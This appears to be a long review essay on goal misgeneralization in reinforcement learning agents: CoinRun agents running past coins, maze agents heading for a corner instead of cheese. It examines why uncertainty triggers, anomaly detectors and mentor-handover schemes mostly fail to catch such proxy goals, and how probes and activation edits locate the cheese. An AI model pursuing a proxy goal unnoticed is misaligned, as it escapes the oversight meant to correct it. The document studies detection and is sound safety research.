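The actor and the critic seem to have learned different proxy goals, even though the critic valued the end of the level and the actor ran there. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the goals matched by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back after overshooting, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

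So the agent had two proxy goals. Its actor had learned to move right and its critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the designers wanted it to get the coin. This suggests a possible trigger, which would fire when the actor keeps choosing moves that lower the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues didn't test such a trigger, so what follows is an inference from their results.

As the agent runs towards a coin in the middle of the level, the actor favours moving right, and the critic's estimate tends to rise as the agent does so. This continues as the agent passes the coin and runs on to the wall. The actor and the critic therefore agree throughout the stretch in which an alarm could have helped the agent get the coin. If the end wall is solid, they never disagree, because the agent can't go past the spot where the critic's estimate is highest. If the wall is permeable, the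 estimate falls after about step 35 and the trigger could fire, but the agent has already passed the coin by then, so the alarm would be useful only if the fallback could send the agent back for it.

The trigger also has practical problems. The critic's estimate may fall in ordinary play, for example when an enemy comes into view, and the threshold would have to allow for such drops. The critic evaluates situations, not actions, so the system would learn that a move was bad only after making it, unless it could simulate the alternatives.

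If the critic had learned to value the coin, its estimate would drop as soon as the agent ran past, while the actor carried on to the right. Langosco and colleagues mention that an actor might misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function, and in that case the disagreement would be informative and early. This signal depends on the actor and critic having goals that conflict at the point where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. In CoinRun, they learned from the same levels through the same image-processing layers, and "move right" and "reach the wall" call for the same moves until the agent gets to the wall. The ensemble in the corridor had the same weakness, because its five policies shared the same mistake and so did not disagree.

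### Two per cent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different fractions of the levels. Random placement in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read its chart as showing that 2% cut the failure rate to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that training with 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which seems too strong.

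An agent that always runs right loses at most 10 points in a level with a displaced coin, so if 2% of levels are like that, it loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. That loss is small, but it means pursuing the intended goal earns more reward than pursuing the proxy, so the two goals no longer fit the reward equally well. Adding more ordinary levels would not create this difference.

The same commenter noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. He suggested that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough, but not make it good at the harder task. If so, some of the goal failures had turned into capability failures, which are at least easier for a trigger to detect.

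A little variety in training doesn't always help either. In one of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, then enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. When the cheese is always near the corner, heading for the corner seldom loses the agent much reward.

### Training where regret is highest

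The 2% result relied on designers who already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for a way to find the levels that reveal a proxy goal without knowing the goal in advance. They use regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the current policy's return there. Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the mouse and reaching it earns 1 point, discounted by 0.999 per step. The best return is about 0.99. A mouse that heads for an empty corner and never reaches the cheese gets 0, so its regret is 0.99. If the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse has almost no regret.

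Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, which rare levels hardly affect. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep supplying levels where the cheese is somewhere the policy doesn't go.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case, and the proof is short. A policy that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε on any mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The levels met in use are one such mix, so the regret there is at most ε as well. (Where the policy can't observe the whole level, the bound also includes whatever regret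 no policy could avoid.)

The adversary needs to select levels with high regret, not simply low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that selected for low reward, it quickly filled its store of levels with ones where the policy scored zero, and the resulting agents failed even on ordinary levels. An agent can't learn anything from a maze with the cheese walled off, because every policy gets a return of zero. The regret is also zero, so an adversary that measures regret correctly doesn't select that maze.

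The experiments testing this idea used three kinds of grid maze, not CoinRun. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible is a good proxy there, but it wastes time in levels with ten keys and three chests.

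Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal in the corner maze and the chest maze until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough, so the 2% figure from CoinRun does not generalize. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents with the intended goal at 1%. The strongest method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of high-regret levels. Given the exact regret, it produced agents with the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one level in 100,000.

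Exact regret requires the best possible return, which the researchers computed with a path-finding algorithm. This is rarely possible outside simple mazes. The practical substitute is to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level instead. This failed in the chest maze. Agents rarely get high returns by chance in levels with few chests, so the recorded best was probably far too low, which made the estimated regret too low as well. The adversary no longer favoured the levels that mattered, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

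The adversary also has to be able to reach revealing levels. When the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward must be correct in those rare levels too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but they acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in just such unusual cases.

Regret is much closer than any of the critic's outputs to the signal that the coin agent's designers lacked. It is high when a policy competently pursues the wrong goal, even if the policy is confident. But computing regret requires the true reward and an estimate of the best possible return. Designers can often get both in a simulator but seldom once the agent is in use, which is a reason to look for goal misgeneralization before deployment.

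### Predicting the goal from the training history

If designers could predict which goal training will produce, they would have less need to catch the wrong one later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict the goals of agents trained in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some were then trained a second time with a different object. This produced 108 agents, and versions trained with an irrelevant extra object in the maze brought the total to 298.

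The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach. The agents' choices were mostly orderly, even though nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects it had never been rewarded for reaching. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted to three-quarters of that agent's pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

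An alarm triggered by incoherent behaviour would therefore have little to detect when these agents choose the wrong object, but more when they choose neither. On average, the agents didn't pursue most objects. An episode in which the agent reached nothing ran for the full 200 steps allowed, so a time limit could have caught those cases.

In Brown and Young's experiment, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in the maze, where their agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The pattern also varied among Brown and Young's agents. One trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will favour colour over shape, or shape over colour.

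Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and when it is the only object present, the agent reaches it with probability

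eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Training raises the values of the goal's features until v reaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 2 and the agent learns all features equally fast, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. When training switches to a red cross, the cross starts with a value of 1 from its colour alone. Red and cross split the remaining 1 equally, so red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, while diamond stays at 1. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent then favours the diamond by about 62 to 38, even though its most recent reward came from crosses.

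The full model lets features differ in how fast the agent learns them and lets training on one feature affect another. It has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They calculated these figures on the same agents they used to fit the model, but its average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when they tested it on agents left out of the fitting. Treating every outcome as equally likely gives an error of 0.368. Accuracy fell to 77.28% when the model used only the final stage of training, but only to 87.10% when it used both stages without their order.

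Designers could use such a model to predict, before deployment, when an agent is likely to pursue an old goal over the new one. So far the model covers one type of network, one kind of maze and at most two stages of training, with a single training run per agent. It also describes goals only by the colours and shapes of objects, so in its present form it could not have predicted that the coin agent would learn to move right.

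## The coin agent when it may ask a mentor for help

The coin agent that Langosco and colleagues recorded fits the argument only if it stays confident while it runs past the coin. The most direct test of the argument is a 2024 experiment by Trinh and colleagues, which used such an agent's action probabilities to decide when it should ask a mentor for help. Each time it asked, the mentor chose its next move.

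### Help for one step at a time

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weak agent learned on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. The mentor learned on the test levels, where the coin could be elsewhere, so running to the end wall was not enough to earn a reward. The weak agent then played the test levels. When a trigger fired, the mentor's action replaced the agent's for a single step. The agent then regained control and could ask for help again at once.

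Five of the trigger types used measures of action uncertainty, such as entropy and the highest action probability. Two more used the anomaly detector Deep SVDD, on either the raw image or the activations of the agent's own network. The thresholds were percentiles of the training scores, so each type gave a series of triggers, from ones that rarely fired to ones that fired often.

An agent that always asks for help will do well, because the mentor then plays the whole level. Trinh and colleagues therefore compared the agent's reward with the share of time steps on which it asked, over 1,000 random seeds. An agent with a good signal earns more reward than one with a poor signal for the same amount of help. Even with 1,000 seeds, if agents using two different methods each collect the coin about 80% of the time, their results can easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance, unless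 the researchers compare them level by level.

### Late requests at the wall

The weak agent earned more with help than without it, whichever of the five measures of action uncertainty decided when it asked. This is easy to achieve, since a mentor that knows where to go should improve the results under almost any pattern of requests. The timing of the requests matters more. Most came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and few came near the coin.

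The action probabilities did change in the new levels, but too late. On the way to the wall, the agent acted as it had in training, and a coin in the middle of the level didn't make it hesitate. In training, the coin was next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level, so the agent had never stood at the wall with nothing there to collect and had not learned to prefer one move to another in that position.

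However, the share of requests at the wall exaggerates this effect. An agent that takes 40 steps to reach the wall and then stands there for 400 spends 91% of its time at the wall, so it would make about 91% of its requests there even if it were equally likely to ask at every step. We need the rate of requests per step in each place to know whether the agent is less confident at the wall. The low number of requests near the coin is misleading for the same reason, since the agent passes the coin in a few steps.

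Random requests are a useful comparison because they also occur mostly where the agent spends most of its time. For the same amount of help, the agent earned more by asking at random than by using any of the action-based measures. Low confidence in its actions apparently led the agent to ask at less useful moments than chance would have.

Suppose the agent spends five steps close enough to the coin for the mentor to change the outcome, perhaps by not jumping. A trigger that fires at random on 20% of steps gives the mentor at least one move there in 67% of runs. A second trigger also fires on 20% of all steps, but mostly at the wall. It fires on only 2% of the steps near the coin, because the agent is confident there, so the mentor gets a move near the coin in about 10% of runs.

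Help at the wall was also less useful than it might have been because it lasted only one step. The mentor can move the agent away from the wall, but if the agent is then confident again, its next move takes it back. This could repeat until time runs out. The mentor can reach a coin further back only if the trigger keeps firing for most of the way. Trinh and colleagues suggest studying longer periods of help in later work, partly because of the drawbacks of switching control back and forth.

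The anomaly scores did somewhat better than the action-based measures, but they only roughly matched random requests for help. Deep SVDD worked better on the agent's activations than on raw images. This isn't evidence that the activations contained information about the displaced coin, because a detector can match random requests without any such information.

### A mentor who keeps control

A follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert*, changes the fallback so that once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. The paper was under submission and available only on request when Benjamin Plaut, the senior author of the 2024 study, summarized it. The project covers CoinRun and the maze in which an agent heads for a corner instead of the cheese, but Plaut gives detailed results only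 for CoinRun in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

The random baseline changes too. The agent now decides at the start of each level, with probability p, whether to hand over. If the agent alone averages N points and the mentor alone averages M, random handover earns

N + p(M − N),

which is a straight line from one to the other. The scale of Plaut's chart runs from about 8.2 to 9.6 points. Taking these as rough values for N and M, handing over half the levels would earn 8.9.

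With 10 points for a coin, an average of 8.2 means that the unaided agent got the coin in about 82% of levels. That is surprisingly often for an agent that ignores coins, but many coins probably lay on its route. The high average leaves only about 1.4 points for any trigger to gain. A perfect trigger would gain nearly all of that by handing over only the 18% of levels in which the agent would miss the coin. Handing over a random 18% of levels to the mentor would gain about a quarter of a point.

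None of the real triggers came close to that, and Plaut calls every method moderately successful at best. An ensemble of networks and Deep SVDD, on images or on activations, did no better than random handover. The two best methods were simple. One used the highest action probability, and the other, which the paper calls "Heuristic", asked for help with a fixed probability q at every step, using no information about the level or the agent.

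This second method works as a clock. Because the handover is permanent, the chance that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

With q at 1%, the mentor has taken over in 30% of runs by step 35 and in 99% by step 500. An agent that quickly touches the coin will usually finish alone, while one that is stuck at the wall will almost certainly get help. Plaut compares the stuck agent to a person who decides to ask for help after working on a task for some time without success. The random baseline ignores everything on the screen, so the two methods' results differ only because they ask at different times, and elapsed time alone helped more than the more sophisticated detectors did.

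The good result for the highest action probability appears to contradict the 2024 study, where random requests beat it. The change of fallback may explain this. In the earlier study, low confidence at the wall brought a single step of help. In the follow-up, it brings a mentor who can walk all the way back to the coin. If the agent still asks for help mostly at the wall, the highest action probability is also tracking how late it is in the episode, and is no better at detecting the coin than before. This is a guess, because Plaut's summary doesn't report where the agent asked for help.

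The baselines also differ. In the 2024 baseline, the agent may randomly ask for help at any step, so help can arrive when it is near the coin or late in the run. In the follow-up's random baseline, handover happens at random at the start, which wastes help on levels the agent would have finished alone. The 2024 baseline is therefore closer to the follow-up's Heuristic than to its random baseline. On that reading, the two studies agree fairly well, since neither shows action uncertainty clearly beating requests spread blindly over the run.

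Plaut points out that the clock works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. Nothing happens to an agent that reaches the wall, and the coin is still there when the mentor arrives. He suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

If the agent reaches a deadly wall at step 35 and q is 1%, the formula implies that the mentor would take over soon enough in only 30% of runs. Raising that to 95% would require a q of about 8%. But then an agent that was going to collect a coin at step 35 would also lose control in 95% of runs. Elapsed time can distinguish a failing run from a successful one only after the successful run would have ended, and in this version the agent is dead by then.

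*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help, even where mistakes are irreversible. Plaut acknowledges that the agent needs to measure perfectly how similar a new state is to earlier ones, which is unrealistic. In CoinRun, the anomaly scores were the attempt to measure this similarity, and they did no better than chance.

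### When the agent lacks skill

Action uncertainty might work better when an agent gets into trouble for lack of skill. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* allows a comparison because its agents struggle mostly for that reason. Danesh and colleagues used their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), to compare 23 methods for deciding when an expert should take over. They evaluated more than 2,600 coordination rules across 19 environments.

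Three of the environments are grid puzzles in which the test grids are larger than the training grids. Eleven are Procgen games, including CoinRun, in which the agent trains on easy levels and then plays hard ones. The other five are simulated robot arm tasks with new object colours and shapes at test time. In the hard CoinRun levels, the coin is still at the end wall, so an agent that had learned to run right would head for the coin anyway and would need help mainly with enemies and gaps.

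The cost of help is part of the score. At each step, the system earns

r = R − αR̄

when the expert acts, where R is the reward from the environment and R̄ is the expert's average reward per step. The weight α runs from 0, when help is free, to 1, when a system that leaves everything to the expert earns roughly zero. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for several values of α, so a method can't win merely by asking often.

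No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Measures based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of them. In one grid puzzle, the agent must get past a strip of lava that kills it on contact. A rule based on the margin between the two most likely actions performed nearly as well there as the best rule the researchers could find. So did a version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's internal features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to a sharp change in uncertainty at the edge of the lava. In this puzzle, the confidence signal changes before the agent makes a fatal mistake, unlike in the levels with a displaced coin.

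This fits the argument's distinction between losing a skill and losing a goal, but the comparison has weaknesses. Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD on its default settings without tuning it. Their appendix also says the system calls the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking for help in the most familiar states. The main text says it calls the expert when the score is above the threshold, so the appendix may just contain a writing error. If the code matched the appendix, though, the results would be unfair to Deep SVDD.

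The choice of thresholds also shows how far the benchmark is from goal misgeneralization. Neither the expert nor the test levels are available in advance, so the benchmark simulates the situation on the training levels. The fully trained agent plays the expert, and a copy with less training plays the agent that needs help. The chosen threshold is the one that works best for this pair. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used this simulation.

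The simulation makes sense for a lack of skill, because the less-trained copy is clumsy in the way the real agent may be on harder levels. It would not work for a displaced coin, because both agents can earn full reward on the training levels by running right, and the simulated expert never has to correct the simulated agent's goal. A threshold chosen this way would be tuned only to detect clumsiness.

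To estimate how much better a rule could do, Danesh and colleagues also trained coordination policies by reinforcement learning on the test levels with the real expert present, which designers couldn't do before deployment. In 10 of the 19 environments, candidate rules found this way did substantially better than the existing methods. Choosing the thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions usually helped little, because a single threshold on a single number was often too simple a rule.

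In 15 of the 19 environments, these trained policies did better when they could see the raw observation than when they had only the agent's internal features or action scores. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop easily usable information about when it needs help. The difference was smaller in the grid puzzles, where an observation is a short symbolic description and the agent's features have less to leave out.

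### With the picture and without it

Trinh and colleagues had made a similar comparison for the displaced coin. They trained two policies on the test levels to decide when the weak agent should ask for help. One received the image on the screen, and the other received only the features that the weak agent's network had computed from it. The researchers then compared how often each policy asked for help with the coin in the level and with the coin removed.

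| What the policy saw | Asked with the coin present | Asked with no coin |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the image never asked for help when there was no coin to get, which was sensible because the mentor is useful for getting the coin. This shows that the image contains enough information for a good trigger, and that a policy can learn to use it. The policy that saw only the features asked more than twice as often when help was worthless as when it was useful. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

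The figures don't quite establish this. The two rates in the second row are far apart, but they could differ even if the features carried no information about the coin, because removing the coin changes what happens in the level. Without a coin, the agent can't finish the level, so it spends longer at the wall. Suppose the policy can't detect coins and asks for help on 20% of steps at the wall and 2% elsewhere. It will ask 6.1% of the time if the agent spends about 23% of its steps at the wall, and 13.4% if the agent spends about 63% of them there. These values are invented, but they show that a policy with no information about the coin could have produced both rates.

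So the second row is compatible with features that omit the coin, and also with features that contain it in a form the policy did not learn to use. Reinforcement learning is an indirect way to search for information, because the policy learned about the coin only to the extent that better-timed requests raised its reward. Asking at the wall may have worked well enough that the policy learned no better rule, so it could have missed a weak or complicated trace of the coin.

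Evidence from another coin agent also counts against the claim that the weak agent's features hold no information about the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agent behaved differently when it could see a displaced coin, so some information about the coin must have passed through its network. Trinh and colleagues' agent used a different network, which may have lost more of that information. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that the weak agent's features gave no usable signal to the policy that decides when to ask for help.

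### Why features learned for one task miss other changes

The failure of the anomaly scores is part of a wider problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the practice of training a classifier on familiar data and then using its uncertainty or its features to detect unfamiliar data. Uncertainty measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual an input looks to that particular network. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source.

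In one simple experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had needed only features that separate cats from vehicles, and by those features dogs look much like cats. They scored each image with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest known class, allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction. A randomly chosen dog got a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen image from the familiar classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50% and perfect detection is 100%.

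The coin agent's training was similar. The coin was always beside the end wall, so the agent could find it using only a feature for the wall, and a separate feature for the coin would have added little reward. Nothing in training required the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall, the way a task with different labels for cats and dogs requires a model to distinguish the two animals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels would add that requirement.

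A displaced coin is also harder to detect than a new kind of animal, because the agent has seen coins, platforms and walls many times and only their arrangement is new. Plaut suggests that the detectors fail because moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those researchers usually test.

Li and colleagues find a second reason for failure, which applies even when the network has learned the right features. A general-purpose distance includes many irrelevant differences, which can hide the relevant one. In tests on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar images from a given set of unfamiliar ones. This improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.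 Choosing the right directions in advance therefore requires knowing which change to expect.

This explains why, in CoinRun, Deep SVDD on raw images did no better than random requests for help, while the trained policy that saw the same images asked when there was a coin and never when there wasn't. The policy had trained on levels with displaced coins and learned from its reward which pixels mattered. The detector had only ordinary levels and no reward, so it gave a coin no more weight than any other small patch of the image.

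A better statistical model of ordinary levels wouldn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data spread around 0 on a line and unfamiliar data around 2. An accurate model of the familiar data scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although almost all the unfamiliar data lie to the right of 0. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, would score points as more unusual the further right they were, which is the best possible ranking here. The accurate model doesn't produce this ranking because the familiar data don't show which side the unfamiliar data will be on.

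Ensembles have a related weakness. Disagreement between their networks estimates the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Li and colleagues argue that as the familiar data grow, this uncertainty shrinks everywhere, including on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with a simple statistical model, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the data increased. If they are right, the ensemble that failed to beat random handover in CoinRun would not improve with training on additional ordinary levels.

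An obvious remedy is to train the network on some unfamiliar examples with their own label. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had learned keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then recognized bottles and cans as something else, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned. For the coin agent, examples of displaced coins would probably help with displaced coins, but they might not help with a proxy goal that the designers had not thought of.

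Li and colleagues studied classifiers that look at single images, whereas an agent provides a monitor with more information, such as the course of a run over time. The follow-up suggests that this information is valuable, since a clock beat every detector that examined frames one at a time. But Li and colleagues' account of why features go missing depends only on what training rewards, and it applies to the coin agent with little change.

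### Looking for the coin directly

A more direct experiment could settle whether the weak agent's network represents the coin. In the simplest version, which needs no training, researchers would take a frame with a displaced coin, erase the coin, run the original and edited frames through the network and compare the activations. The agent's position, the enemies and the distance to the wall would be the same in both frames, so time spent at the wall would not confound the comparison. If the activations at some layer never changed, no monitor that read only that layer could detect the coin.

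The activations would probably differ a little between a level with the coin and the same level without it, since the pixels differ. To find out whether the difference is regular enough to be useful, researchers would train a probe on activations from many such pairs, labeled "coin" or "no coin", and test it on levels it had not seen. They would have to vary the coin's position, because on ordinary levels a probe could score perfectly by detecting the wall. Running the same probe at every layer would show where the network loses information about the coin.

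Li and colleagues built a classifier of this kind for their image networks, as a standard against which to measure the detectors. It was linear, meaning that it could only add up the features with fixed weights, and they trained it on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. They call the classifier's own error irreducible, and even for the largest network they tested, it was over 5% on the hardest set of images. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a classifier that combined the features in more complicated ways might do better. But the classifier still helps explain why a detector fails. If the classifier succeeds where the detector fails, the detector has missed information that is in the network, whereas if both fail, the information may be gone.

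The remedy for the coin agent depends on whether a probe can find the coin in the weak agent's features. If it can, Trinh and colleagues' inference would be wrong, and a monitor that read the right direction in those features could raise an alarm while the coin was still ahead. If the probe failed at the late layers but succeeded at the early ones, the monitor would need to read the early ones. If it failed at every layer, the only remedy would be to give the monitor the image or train the agent differently. Researchers have searched a maze agent's internals in a similarly direct way for the cheese it ignores.

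Even a successful probe would detect only that a level contains a coin, which is also true of every ordinary level, so it could not by itself signal goal misgeneralization. A useful monitor would have to compare the coin's position with the agent's course and raise an alarm when the agent was about to leave the coin behind. The designers would have to write that rule and supply the labels for training the probe, and they could do so only if they already suspected that the agent had learned to run to the wall.

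## The maze agent: is the ignored cheese still represented in the network?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and other researchers later searched one agent's network for a representation of the cheese. The agent, drawn as a mouse, starts in the bottom left corner and sees the whole maze at once. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In the simplest version, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues then put it on a random square, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner.

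### How far from the corner the cheese can be

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed in regions from 1 to 16 squares wide. The agents trained on wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 of these networks. The two with the smallest regions, 1 and 2 squares wide, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares. The layout of the mazes suggests why. The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* points out that, with the bottom left square at (0, 0), every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. A 2×2 region therefore contains the corner and at most two other open squares, both next to it. A mouse that heads for the corner will either cross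 the cheese on its way or end up one step from it, so training did little to reward looking for the cheese.

A 5×5 region has at least nine open squares, so the cheese is in the corner itself at most one time in nine, and it may be down a side passage. A mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would often miss it. Mini and colleagues mainly studied a network trained with this 5×5 region, so the network had needed to find cheese during training, though only near the corner.

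This mouse doesn't always ignore the cheese. Mini and colleagues looked at 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and there was a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the corner or the decision square. A simple statistical model using three such distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success.

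The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although only steps affect the discounted reward. In one maze, the mouse took a four-square detour to get the cheese, but in another, where the cheese was further from the corner, it wouldn't take a two-square one.

### Finding the activations that track the cheese

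The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes the search, which began with much the same comparison that could settle the question for the coin agent. The researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and recorded the activations at a layer about halfway through. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the screen. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and called the resulting 32,768 differences the "cheese vector".

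One of the researchers looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly but reliably reduced the mouse's tendency to seek cheese, with no other visible effect. The team moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive values moved with it.

Patterns picked out by eye can be misleading, so Mini and colleagues tested them by swapping activations between mazes. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved.

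Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it 11% of the time. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely by carrying information about where the cheese is, but they also carry something else, because otherwise the second figure would have been close to zero.

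A different measure gave a weaker result. The swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes when the second maze was chosen at random, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The researchers had expected a larger effect. Averaging probably hides much of the effect at the few squares where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner, because most squares are in corridors where both lie in the same direction.

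### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues next tried to steer the mouse by editing the network's activations, without retraining. In the simplest edit, they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen square. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They could redirect it more easily to squares near its usual route to the top right corner than to squares far from that route.

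To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and recorded the probability of every move on the direct route there. They scored each route by the geometric mean of these probabilities, to make long and short routes comparable. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

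These per-step scores are easy to misread as success rates. If the mouse makes the right move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it follows the whole route without a mistake only 1.3% of the time. With a probability of 0.695, it does so 2.6% of the time. The mouse can still reach its destination after a wrong turn, so neither percentage measures how often it gets there.

Other edits added or subtracted a whole pattern of activations. Besides the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector". They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one.

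| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the rest of the network. That would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network had already detected the cheese. But the explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the edited network behaved differently from an unedited network with no cheese in the maze. A vector made in one maze also worked in others if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze.

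A commenter on the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing what it seeks, because motivation must be made of simple computations like this one. For a monitor, a plain record of the cheese's location would be more useful than a motivation, because the record would still be there when the mouse was heading for the corner.

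### From the cheese to the corner

Signals later in the same network are a much less reliable guide to the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose a move. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese goes up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed greatly between them, and its high values meant "go up". High values in channel 73 meant "go right".

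When the cheese was in the training region, these channels almost always pointed to it. The next test used mazes with the cheese elsewhere and the mouse on the decision square. When channel 73 was high, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, about as often as in training. But going right led to the cheese in only 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%.

So the layers that choose the move responded to the signal as they had in training, but the signal no longer meant the same thing. (Decision squares were also closer to the cheese in the training-like mazes, and the author didn't control for this.) An alarm for unusual values in channel 73 would probably have missed these failures, because the author selected them for having the high values that accompany success in training.

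Editing the network confirmed that these channels influence the mouse's moves. With the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse seldom needs to go up, so a false "go up" signal should hurt its performance. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes where the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The author guesses that the mouse learned to go to the corner first and to seek cheese later, and that training stopped before the old goal had disappeared.

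### Encoded, used and monitorable

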